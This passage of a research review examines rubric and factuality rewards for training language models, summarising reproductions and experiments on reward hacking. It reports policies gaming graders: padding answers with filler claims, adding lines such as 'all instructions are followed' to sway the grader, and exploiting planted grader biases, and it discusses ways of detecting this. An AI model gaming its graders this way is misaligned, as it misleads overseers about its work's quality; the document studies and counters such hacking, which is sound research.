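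These examples come from a first run that left out the relevance term by mistake. A second run with the full reward behaved much the same, and longer lists of filler still correlated with higher rewards. This confirms that the formula rewards filler, as expected from its arithmetic.

This doesn't show that training produced the filler. Among the models that wrote full biographies, the share of biographies with filler ranged from 36% to 46%, with FactGRPO at the low end. Subtracting the relevant supported claims from all supported claims gives 1.4 filler claims per biography for the untrained model and 1.1 for FactGRPO. On Alpaca-Fact, the figures are 4.0 and 4.4. The average reward hardly rose during training, from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. A policy whose reward stays almost flat has not learned to exploit it, although Amatya and colleagues call the filler reward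 hacking. The published experiment, in which training ran far longer, gives better evidence of reward hacking.

### How much the measurement matters

Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact, FAITH aside. Other choices moved the scores too. The table shows their effect on the untrained model and on its gap with FactGRPO, in points:

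| Change in measurement | Untrained model | FactGRPO minus untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies: all claims → relevant claims | 35.1 → 28.3 | −0.9 → +1.8 |
| Biographies: web search → Wikipedia article | 35.1 → 14.0 | −0.9 → above zero |
| Biographies: F1 with K = 5 → K = 29 | 44.2 → 33.1 | +2.2 → +1.6 |
| TruthfulQA: GPT-4o → gpt-oss-120b as judge | 41.6 → 46.6 | −18.5 → −17.2 |

(The row for K uses FactGRPO's first run.) Amatya and colleagues conclude that such choices affect the results more than any training method does. That is true of absolute scores, so figures from different papers shouldn't be compared directly. Luo and colleagues, for example, run VeriScore with GPT-5 and set K separately for each subject area. But K and the judge make little difference to the measured gain when a developer tests the model the same way before and after training.

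The measured gain depends on the evidence source. Passages from a person's Wikipedia article supported only about two-fifths of the claims that web search supported. FactGRPO was significantly more precise than the untrained model when judged against Wikipedia, but slightly less precise when judged against web search results. Neither source is clearly right, because Wikipedia articles omit many true facts and a web search can return pages about somebody else with the same name.

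Claim extraction also adds noise. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice, the two lists of claims were identical for fewer than half of the answers.

Two members of the team also labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic labels. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 97% of the claims VeriScore had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so VeriScore makes models look less factual than they are. They also confirmed 99% of the claims the relevance judge had kept but only 55% of those it had removed, so the true loss from irrelevant claims is probably smaller than 4 to 15 points.

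### How far the failure counts against the Meta reward

The FactGRPO run lasted 400 steps, compared with about 3,700 in the original. It trained only a rank-32 adapter, a small set of weights added to the model, whereas Chen and colleagues updated the whole model. Amatya and colleagues predicted before the run that the gain would fall far below the published one, and they say the result shows what can be achieved with a tenth of the training, so it doesn't measure what the method can do. Excluding the 70-billion-parameter FLAME models, all their reproductions in the original set-ups took about 80 GPU-hours, equivalent to little more than an hour on the 72 GPUs of the Meta experiment.

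The short run can't explain the whole gap, because the results diverge before reinforcement learning starts. In the published experiment, the supervised stage alone raised precision on biographies from 25.9% to 36.5%, half of the total gain. When Amatya and colleagues trained on the 3,000 examples that Meta released for this stage, precision went from 35.1% to 35.3%. On Alpaca-Fact, precision rose from 60.2% to 70.1% in the published experiment but fell from 61.8% to 61.6% in the reproduction. Detail did decrease on both tests, as in the published experiment.

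Nobody has explained this difference. Differences in measurement may explain part of it, since the same untrained model scored about 9 points higher on biographies in the reproduction, which used a larger set of people.

Amatya and colleagues asked all five original teams about discrepancies between their papers and their released code or data. Only the FAITH team replied before publication. It supplied the missing training data for the correcting model and confirmed that one configuration file was lost. No team appears to have responded publicly yet. Two of the study's four authors, Pratuat Amatya and Vinay Setty, work at Factiverse, a fact-checking company that might benefit if training fails to make models reliable. Amatya and colleagues have released their code, data and trained models, so others can check the work.

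### What would settle the question

The next step that takes the least compute is to repeat only the supervised stage of the Meta experiment, with the released examples and full fine-tuning. The original used 8 GPUs and one pass through 3,000 examples. If precision on the original 183 biographies doesn't rise by about 10 points, the cause lies in the data, the code or the measurement, and there is no reason yet to run reinforcement learning.

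If it does rise, the experimenters should do the full run of about 3,700 steps with several random seeds, since Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once. They should save the model at regular intervals and score every version on all six original benchmarks, alongside the untrained and supervised models. They would need the original VeriScore models for comparison with the published figures, and a second measure that counts only relevant claims. People who don't know which model wrote which answer should check a sample of claims for truth, relevance and specificity. A real gain would mean more relevant, correct facts and fewer errors in every seed, whether the evidence comes from web search or Wikipedia.

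## Published training experiments with rubric rewards

Since mid-2025, researchers have also used rubrics to train models for medicine, science, everyday instructions and research planning, and nearly all report gains. Those gains are weaker evidence of improvement when the test is also graded by checklist, because a model trained to satisfy one checklist will probably do well on another.

### Who writes the criteria

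The best-known human-written rubrics are in HealthBench (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubric research, gives the total as 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. Each model tested gets an overall score and separate scores for five aspects of quality. Researchers also train models on part of HealthBench and test them on the rest.

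Language models write most training rubrics because physicians' time is expensive. For *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o to write rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and o3-mini for about as many science questions. Both models worked from reference answers and wrote an average of 7.5 criteria per question.

Such a rubric inherits the faults of its question and reference answer. One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents but recommends starting with about 150, and the rubric makes the 150 figure essential. An answer that gives good reasons for a different dose fails this item. Another item gives credit for using the patient's weight and blood values in the explanation, though the question already states them. One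 science question mentions "immulcifiers", apparently a mistake for emulsifiers, and its rubric gives credit for explaining how immulcifiers affect solubility.

### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. On HealthBench, their best rubric method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on the grader's plain 1-to-10 rating. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, it scored up to 7% higher.

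GPQA-Diamond is the more independent test because it has fixed correct answers and no rubric. HealthBench is much closer to the training. Although physicians rather than models wrote its criteria, it also scores answers against a checklist, and GPT-4o-mini was the grader in both training and testing.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. In the rubric runs, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one rating.

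| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rating, with a model's rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rating, with a model's rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rating, with the physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone improved on the plain rating by 7.8 points, a rubric written without one by 8.1, and a rubric based on one by 12.0. The combined gain is less than the sum of the separate gains, so the two aids overlap a good deal, presumably because the grader can learn from either one what a good answer should contain. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpasses the reference-answer method, but the lead in the table is only 0.3 points.

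The small lead of the model-written rubrics over the physician-written ones may not mean much either, because what looks like the same set-up scored 35.9% in this comparison and 37.2% in another. In the other comparison, Gunjal and colleagues removed parts of the rubric. Keeping only the essential items lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, removing the pitfall items made no difference, and removing the category labels raised it to 38.8%. A broad list of criteria seems to have helped more than careful weights did. However, a fixed list of four general criteria, such as being concise and free of factual errors, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

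The rubrics didn't have to come from a strong model. Without reference answers, rubrics from GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, and rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, about the same size as the policy, led to 31.9%.

### One rating or many verdicts

Gunjal and colleagues also tried grading each criterion separately and adding up the weighted results. The single rating based on the whole rubric produced the strongest policies overall. They describe the weighted sum as easier to control and interpret, but brittle.

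This result is some evidence against factored evaluation, which predicts that a judge does better on small, separate questions. It is still consistent with the idea that criteria help, because the winning grader had them too. But the benefit apparently came from telling the grader what to look for, and it didn't require judging each item separately.

However, the comparison changes both whether the grader judges the criteria separately and whether a fixed formula or the grader weighs them. The formula may be the weaker part. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that with a sum, an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. The kitchen burn answer, for example, scored 0.67 without naming the signs that call for a doctor. A grader that reads the whole rubric can treat such an omission as more serious. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric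 Rewards* (2026) keeps the sum but sets the reward to zero if the answer fails any essential criterion, so the burn answer would get no reward.

Badly worded items may also have put the weighted sum at a disadvantage, since it relies on pitfalls being worded positively, as in the burn rubric. But Gunjal and colleagues' instructions for writing medical rubrics allow pitfalls that begin "Does not mention" and carry a negative weight. The pitfall in the sodium bicarbonate example takes this form, describing an answer that fails to mention the risks of correcting the acidosis too fast. If that item entered the weighted sum unchanged, an answer would earn 0.9 for leaving out a safety warning. A grader that sees the word "pitfall" and the rest of the list would be more likely to apply the item as intended. Pitfalls make up 13% of the medical criteria, but it is unclear how many have this problem.

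Chen, Han and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhang, who found that on tasks requiring completeness, judges with a detailed rubric did better when they assessed the answer as a whole than when they took one criterion at a time. Judging each criterion separately made it harder to notice what the answer had left out.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) makes the opposite case with a simple model of a judge comparing two answers. Let Δ be the difference between the answers on one criterion, α the weight of that criterion, and Z the combined effect of all the others. A judge who looks only at that criterion responds to Δ. A judge who compares the answers as wholes responds to

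αΔ + Z.

Z can hide or reverse the difference on the one criterion. With K equally weighted criteria, α is 1/K, and the comparison carries on the order of 1/K² as much information about that criterion, or about a hundredth for a ten-item rubric.

The calculation shows why separate grading is better for teaching one skill, but not which reward is better for the whole answer, where Z is part of the quality being measured. Separate grading should help most when the grader tends to overlook criteria, and a single rating should help most when the criteria are hard to weigh against each other. An experimenter could test this by having one model grade each criterion separately and a second model turn the list of verdicts into a rating. If that beat both existing methods, grading the criteria separately would be useful, and the problem would be adding up the verdicts with a fixed sum.

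Giving each answer a single rating for the whole rubric takes fewer grader calls than grading each criterion separately. With 16 answers per prompt and an average of 7.5 criteria, it takes 16 calls instead of 120. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, also object that adding up separate verdicts can give the same reward to quite different sets of verdicts. They estimate how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates good answers from bad, then infer the answer's quality from the whole pattern of verdicts, as an examiner might with test questions.

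#### Small graders

A rubric should help most when the grader can't identify what a good answer needs without one. To test this, Gunjal and colleagues took about 3,000 clinician-approved answers from HealthBench and had OpenAI's o3 write a worse version of each. Graders of every size picked the better answer more often with a rubric, and the smaller ones improved most.

They also trained policies with four different graders. The policies scored as follows:

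| Grader | Plain rating | Rating with rubric | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 22.0% | 26.7% | 4.7 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 24.9% | 25.0% | 0.1 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 25.4% | 26.2% | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% | 2.6 |

The smallest grader gained the most from the rubric here too, but the next smallest gained almost nothing, so the evidence that rubrics help small graders in training comes mainly from one model. That model was no larger than the policy it graded, yet with the rubric it trained a better policy than the 32-billion-parameter grader did without one. However, a stronger model had written the rubric from a reference answer, so some of the judging was arguably done before the small grader was used.

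### The same judge with and without a checklist

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to follow instructions from real chatbot users. To write the checklists, they had four small models produce answers of varying quality. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then listed the ways an answer could fail and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100.

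The same large model scored two answers to each prompt on each item from 0 to 100, and Viswanathan and colleagues averaged 25 such scores to reduce noise. Where a program could check an item, such as whether a sentence contains a given word, they averaged its result with the model's score. They kept the 40% of answer pairs whose scores differed most on at least one item and used DPO to train the policy towards the answer with the higher weighted average. The grading took about four days on eight H100 GPUs and the training about three hours.

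Their most useful baseline used the same judge and nearly the same prompt, also with 25 scores, but no checklist:

| Benchmark | Before training | Judge alone | Judge with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | 36.2 | 33.4 | 37.1 |

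Training on the judge's scores without the checklist made the policy slightly worse on all five benchmarks, possibly because the judge alone sometimes scored bad responses as highly as good ones. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, it gave 100 points to both a correct translation and a garbled mixture of languages. With the checklist, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the garbled one 0.

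The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the checklist version used several times as much grading, with 25 scores for every item, and had programs to help. Viswanathan and colleagues also didn't try a single rating of the whole checklist. Their result and Gunjal and colleagues' finding both show that criteria help, but only Gunjal and colleagues tested whether to grade them separately.

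The first three benchmarks check whether an answer meets stated constraints, which is close to what the checklists reward, although other researchers wrote those tests. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use ordinary requests and compare whole answers. Training with checklists raised the Arena-Hard score by 3.3 points and the AlpacaEval score by 0.9. DPO with Skywork, a leading reward model, did better on both, reaching 55.1 and 41.5. But it lowered the FollowBench score to 69.5, so only the checklists improved all five scores.

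Early in the project, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore added one item to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the request directly, stay on topic, and use a suitable tone.

### Research plans judged by experts

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) relied on people who knew the subject for the final judging of open-ended answers, whereas the experiments described so far relied on models.

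The policy, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, had to write a plan for a research goal. Llama 4 extracted training samples from published papers. Each sample contained a research goal, a reference solution and a rubric listing requirements that any good plan should meet. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked the best sample from each paper and cut its rubric to ten requirements. The machine-learning set had 6,872 training goals. A frozen copy of the policy from before training graded the plans using the rubric and the reference solution, neither of which the policy saw. A plan satisfied a requirement only if the relevant part of the plan also followed all seven general guidelines, such as being specific and economical. The reward was the share of requirements satisfied, minus 1 if the plan exceeded 750 words or lacked the required layout. The word limit was necessary because plans had grown much longer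 in early runs.

Twenty-five machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 new goals, with three experts on each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons, and its average mark rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. On particular questions, their preferences varied widely:

| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
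| Meets the requirements of the goal | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Sound investigation | 72.5% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

The result in the last row is expected from a reward made of presence-based criteria. Nearly every item rewards including something, so the policy packed more into the 750-word limit. The guideline on cost and effort should have limited this, but the grader applied it poorly. It rated the plans as increasingly economical during training, while Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger grader that didn't supply the reward, rated them less economical.

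The overall scores diverged too. After about 120 steps, the policy's reward kept rising but Claude's score no longer kept pace, and Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100. Without this second grader, they would have had no obvious reason to stop. (Other experiments have looked specifically for rubric gains that are hollow.)

The experts' preference is the most independent result in this section because they judged usefulness by their own standards. Goel and colleagues also report relative gains of 12% to 22% as judged by a panel of three leading models, but the panel graded with the same kind of rubrics used in training. When the panel compared plans under the experts' instructions, its majority verdicts agreed only modestly with the experts' (Cohen's kappa of 0.297).

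Smaller runs with a 4-billion-parameter policy offer some evidence on whether a judge can supervise a model as strong as itself. By Claude's grading, the policy met 12.0% of rubric items before training and 21.7% after training with a copy of itself as the grader. A run twice as long with a 30-billion-parameter grader brought it to 23.3%. Goel and colleagues then removed the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which raised the score to 29.7%. Removing the goal-specific rubrics lowered that to 20.9%, and removing the general guidelines lowered it to 19.8%.

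A grader no stronger than the policy can produce a gain that a much stronger model also detects. This grader, however, relied on a rubric and a solution that another model had extracted from a finished paper. The judging had therefore been split into separate criteria before grading began, with the paper available.

### Larger rubric collections and newer results

*Reinforcement Learning With Rubric Anchors* (2025) describes training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with over 10,000 rubrics from people, models or both. According to Chen, Han and colleagues, some criteria can veto a reward and others guard against reward hacking. With just over 5,000 training samples, the model improved by 5.2% on open-ended benchmarks, especially in the humanities, and beat the much larger DeepSeek-V3 by 2.4%.

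In a later outside test, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared the released model with its starting model. The released model scored higher on several open-ended benchmarks, with the largest gain on Arena-Hard, but lower on IFEval and IFBench, which test whether a model follows precise instructions. None of these tests reused the training rubrics. The lower scores suggest that training on rubrics for style and substance doesn't automatically preserve a model's ability to follow details such as a required format.

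*RubricHub* (2026) used a larger set of about 110,000 rubrics, which models generated and then made more demanding. After training on them, Qwen3-14B surpassed GPT-5 on HealthBench. This is striking for a 14-billion-parameter model, but HealthBench is again a rubric test. Qwen3-14B is unlikely to know more medicine than GPT-5. It may have learned to cover the points that graders look for, which can be useful to patients without making the model better at medicine. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), in which the policy grades its own answers, likewise limited its experiments to HealthBench.

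Rubric training doesn't always make answers longer. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on prompts with complicated instructions and about seven expert-checked criteria each. On 81 validation prompts, the average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while the average answer length fell from 1,097 to 733 tokens. The gain is probably somewhat inflated, because the criteria came from the same collection as the training criteria and the same 81 prompts were also used to choose the best version of the model. The result still shows that a policy can score better on a checklist by writing less.

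Tests that use no rubric are less common. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) groups criteria by the ability they measure and gives extra training on the weak ones. It reports gains in scientific question answering of up to 7.43 over the starting model and up to 7.60 over reinforcement learning without this structure. If both figures cover the same tests, the unstructured training must have made the model slightly worse on at least one test.

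Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a small model to rewrite search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites, and Bansal and colleagues turned their reasons into a rubric of four criteria. Their argument for a graded reward starts from GRPO. If an answer succeeds with probability p and the reward is only 0 or 1, all the answers in a group of G get the same reward with probability

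p^G + (1 − p)^G.

If a model answers a hard prompt correctly 10% of the time, all eight answers in a group will fail about 43% of the time, and the policy learns nothing from those groups under a binary reward. In one experiment, rewards differed within 44% of groups under a graded reward but within only 6.5% under a binary one.

The trained model's searches improved by up to 6% on a measure of whether the right passage appears among the top three results. This measure doesn't use the rubric, but the reward combined the rubric score with a similar measure of retrieval. The gain could therefore have come mostly from partial credit for retrieval rather than from the experts' criteria.

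Mehta and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence that rubric training carries over to other tasks. They trained models with 4 to 235 billion parameters on expert-written criteria for complex instructions, and the models also improved on agent benchmarks not seen in training, according to the survey by Chen, Han and colleagues. Many other methods in the survey update the criteria as the policy changes.

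## Diagnostic experiments on how models exploit rubrics

A rubric score can rise because the answers improve, because the grader gives undeserved credit, or because the rubric rewards the wrong things. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried to distinguish these causes in training runs at Scale AI.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical or 19,800 science prompts, using rubrics from *RubricHub*. In each subject, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini also supplied the reward in *Rubrics as Rewards*, so researchers do use the weak grader in practice. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics and instructions, but its verdicts weren't used in training. On the model's answers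 before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong grader agreed on 92% in both subjects.

### Credit that the panel refuses

Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the policy's answers to 300 test prompts and picked out the criteria that the training grader now credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel models reject:

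exploitation rate = Σ(w × N × J) / Σ(w × N),

where w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 if the criterion is newly credited, and J is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Suppose the answer about the kitchen burn gains credit for naming the danger signs (weight 1.0) and for mentioning the healing time (0.3). If the panel unanimously rejects the first and accepts the second, the rate is 1.0/1.3 ≈ 77%. If even one panel model accepts the first, the rate is 0. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore call their figures lower bounds.

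| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the training reward kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The policy improved before it began to gain mostly false credit, and it still ended well above its starting point. This would not count as reward hacking under the strict test in *Correlated Proxies*, which requires the trained policy to be worse than the original.

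Results were similar on HealthBench, which Mahmoud and colleagues did not use in training. The policy trained with the weak grader rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. (Mahmoud and colleagues put the loss at a quarter, but their scores give 19%.) The policy trained with the strong grader finished at 0.316. Larger policies, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, also exploited the weak grader more as training went on. Their exploitation rate again began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, although the panel scored them higher overall.

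The rate is a share of new credit, so it can rise even if exploitation doesn't. The policy writes new answers at each checkpoint, so a grader that makes random mistakes will credit some criteria for the first time even if the policy has stopped changing. As real improvements become rarer, those mistakes make up more of the new credit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring the fraction of all criteria that the training grader accepts and a stronger grader rejects. In the Scale AI runs, the widening gap between the two reward curves is better evidence of exploitation than the level of the rate.

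The rates for the strong grader are harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how well each grader agreed with experts on about 3,200 criteria in each subject, using macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally. The panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong grader scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and the weak one 76.3 and 74.5. Because the strong grader agreed with the experts about as well as the panel models did, some of its "exploited" criteria may just be cases where equally good graders disagree.

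Requiring a unanimous panel didn't help much, with scores of 80.5 and 80.3. Similarly, *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics made judges agree more with each other but not with humans. Human disagreement may also limit how closely model graders can match experts. In *PRBench* (2025), a set of professional tasks graded by criteria, the better model graders agreed with experts about as well as two experts agreed with each other (kappa of about 0.60 and 0.59). Goel and colleagues found that model judges graded research plans more strictly than experts did, so a panel may also deny credit that people would give.

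### Three ways of being too generous

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader gave credit and the whole panel refused it. GPT-5.4 read the graders' explanations and wrote one sentence explaining why each error happened. A smaller model then sorted these explanations into three groups. The examples below are made up, except for the criterion about pregnancy, which comes from the rubrics.

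| Error | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Names three signs of infection and explains each | Names three signs and explains none |
| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | Explains why butter is bad for a burn | Only says not to use butter |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | States that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy | States that blood volume increases in pregnancy |

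The graders made the first kind of error despite an explicit instruction that a criterion with several parts is met only if every part is met. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three shares were almost the same for both graders, in both subjects and throughout training.

Mahmoud and colleagues take this stability as a sign that the errors are fundamental to grading by rubric. But the groups are so broad that nearly any overgenerous verdict would fit one of them. The stable shares do indicate that the policy wrote more and more answers that almost met a criterion, which the grader counted as meeting it, rather than discovering one special trick.

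### Text aimed at the grader

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, rewarding an answer only if it met every criterion. One lenient verdict can then change the result from no reward to full reward. In early runs, the policy found a trick and began adding sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers.

Given a prompt for number jokes for a kindergarten class, the policy wrote five jokes, each followed by a note on which requirements it met. It then added that the set was suitable for kindergarteners, revised one joke, and printed the whole set twice more. Given a prompt for a party invitation with only five exclamation points, the policy wrote the invitation, counted its exclamation points, and rewrote the text several times to reduce them.

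He, Li and colleagues interpret such passages as attempts to mislead the grader. The passages also look like working notes that ended up in the answer. Training could have reinforced them in either case, because a grader may accept a claim of compliance or, given four versions of an invitation, credit whichever one meets the criterion.

The team used two countermeasures. They trained the grader on human verdicts, which raised its agreement with people from an F1 of 0.515 to 0.728. They also added two criteria to every rubric, one requiring a clean answer without material such as long self-evaluations and the other requiring a complete last sentence. He, Li and colleagues say the added criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments. They support this with a qualitative comparison and one pair of answers rather than a count of how often the notes appeared.

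The final model met every criterion on 58.1% of the *AdvancedIF* prompts, up from 51.4%, as graded by o3-mini, which was not used to supply the training reward. A version trained on the fraction of criteria met reached 53.6%. The benchmark favours the all-or-nothing reward in this comparison because it also gives no partial credit. On IFEval, which uses programs to check whether responses follow the instructions, the final model's score rose from 89.9 to 90.0, though there was little room for improvement.

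### Planting a known bias

An ordinary grader has many biases at once, and nobody has a complete list of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built CHERRL, a training environment in which they add one known bias to the grader and watch whether the policy finds it. The reward is

r = s + 0.5 × b,

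where s is the score from an ordinary rubric grader and b is 1 if a second grader detects the planted feature. An answer with a clean score of 0.6 and the feature gets 1.1, more than a perfect answer without it. The four planted features were particular words, warm closing phrases, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed format with three parts.

Wang, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B once with each feature on instruction-following prompts and once on health questions from HealthBench. They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which two signals both crossed a threshold. One was the gap between the full reward and the clean score, and the other was the share of top-scoring answers that contained the feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result. Six of the eight runs showed hacking:

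| Prompts | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Warm closing | 1.02 | 68 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appears in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, before hacking begins. If 20% of good answers and 32% of bad answers contain self-praise, the ratio is (0.20/0.80)/(0.32/0.68) ≈ 0.53. Within each set of prompts, the lower the ratio, the later hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with the good answers it is common in, and that the lower scores of bad answers hinder this when the feature is common in them instead.

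Six runs are weak evidence for a rule, and how often a feature appears may matter as much as where it appears. Two runs showed no hacking, one with the warm closing planted in the instruction prompts and the other with the three-part format planted in the health questions. Wang, Hao and colleagues attribute this to how rarely those features appeared.

Once a feature appeared in the policy's answers, it usually spread quickly. The share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points in the next 100 steps in every hacked run except the one with the three-part format. The untrained model also produced that format least reliably when Wang, Hao and colleagues asked for it, in 66% of attempts compared with at least 95% for each of the other features. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the start of hacking in the word run on health questions from step 133 to step 70, but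 hardly changed how fast the format spread once it had appeared.

Policies that hacked the reward learned much less from the rubrics than they could have. On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. The policies that hacked the reward through words or warm closings rose only to 44.4 and 43.2, and the one that praised itself fell to 36.1. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, all three hacked policies scored below the untrained model's 31.7, and the self-praising policy again scored lowest, at 23.7.

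The "clean" grader lacks the planted bias but may have others. Two members of the team regraded answers from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the clean grader's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is small compared with the planted bonus of 0.5. Real biases are probably much smaller than 0.5, so the experiment is better evidence of which kinds of bias a policy can find, and in what order, than of how soon it would find them in an ordinary run.

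### Noticing when to stop

Outside such an environment, developers don't have a clean score, and grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, which needs no outside grader. It measures how close the policy's ordinary behaviour has come to its behaviour when it can see the rubric.

To calculate it, they put the rubric into the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each of 300 questions. The same policy then computes how probable each answer is with the rubric in the prompt and without it. The gap is

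Δ = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it).

Suppose the typical token of such an answer has probability 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it. The gap is then ln 0.4 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the gap shrinks to about −0.11. A gap near zero means that the policy writes much the same answer without the rubric as with it.

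In each of the four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With the weak grader, the training reward peaked at or near the end of the run, so it did not show when the panel's score peaked. But the benefit of stopping at the right moment was modest. In the medical runs with policies of three sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training reward's peak.

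These measurements also show how much a rubric score depends on guessing what the rubric contains. The panel scored the untrained model 0.25 on the medical prompts without the rubric and 0.75 with the rubric in its prompt. The second score is about twice the best that any checkpoint from the weak grader's run achieved without the rubric. Many criteria state the fact that the answer must include, so the higher score doesn't mean that the model already knew the medicine.

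Wang, Hao and colleagues had a language-model agent search the training logs for the point where hacking began. The agent saw prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but not the clean scores. It compared early and late answers, guessed what the shortcut was, and narrowed down the steps at which it spread. Its estimates fell within 16 steps of the reference step in five of the six hacked runs. In the run with the three-part format, where the change was gradual, its estimate was 82 steps late. A simpler monitor that examined sampled steps one at a time failed to detect the hacking in three runs. Each search cost about five cents. However, all the planted features leave a visible pattern in the text, and an agent might find it much harder to spot a policy that has learned to add plausible but unneeded facts.

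The self-internalization gap compares the policy with a version of itself that follows the rubric, so developers can't use it to detect that the rubric is wrong. In the runs with the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end.

### What a good grader still rewards

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the untrained model with the final policy from the medical run that used the strong grader. The panel of three models judged each pair of answers to 500 prompts twice, once with the rubric and once without. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

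In the second comparison, the judges rated every answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then gave an overall rating:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

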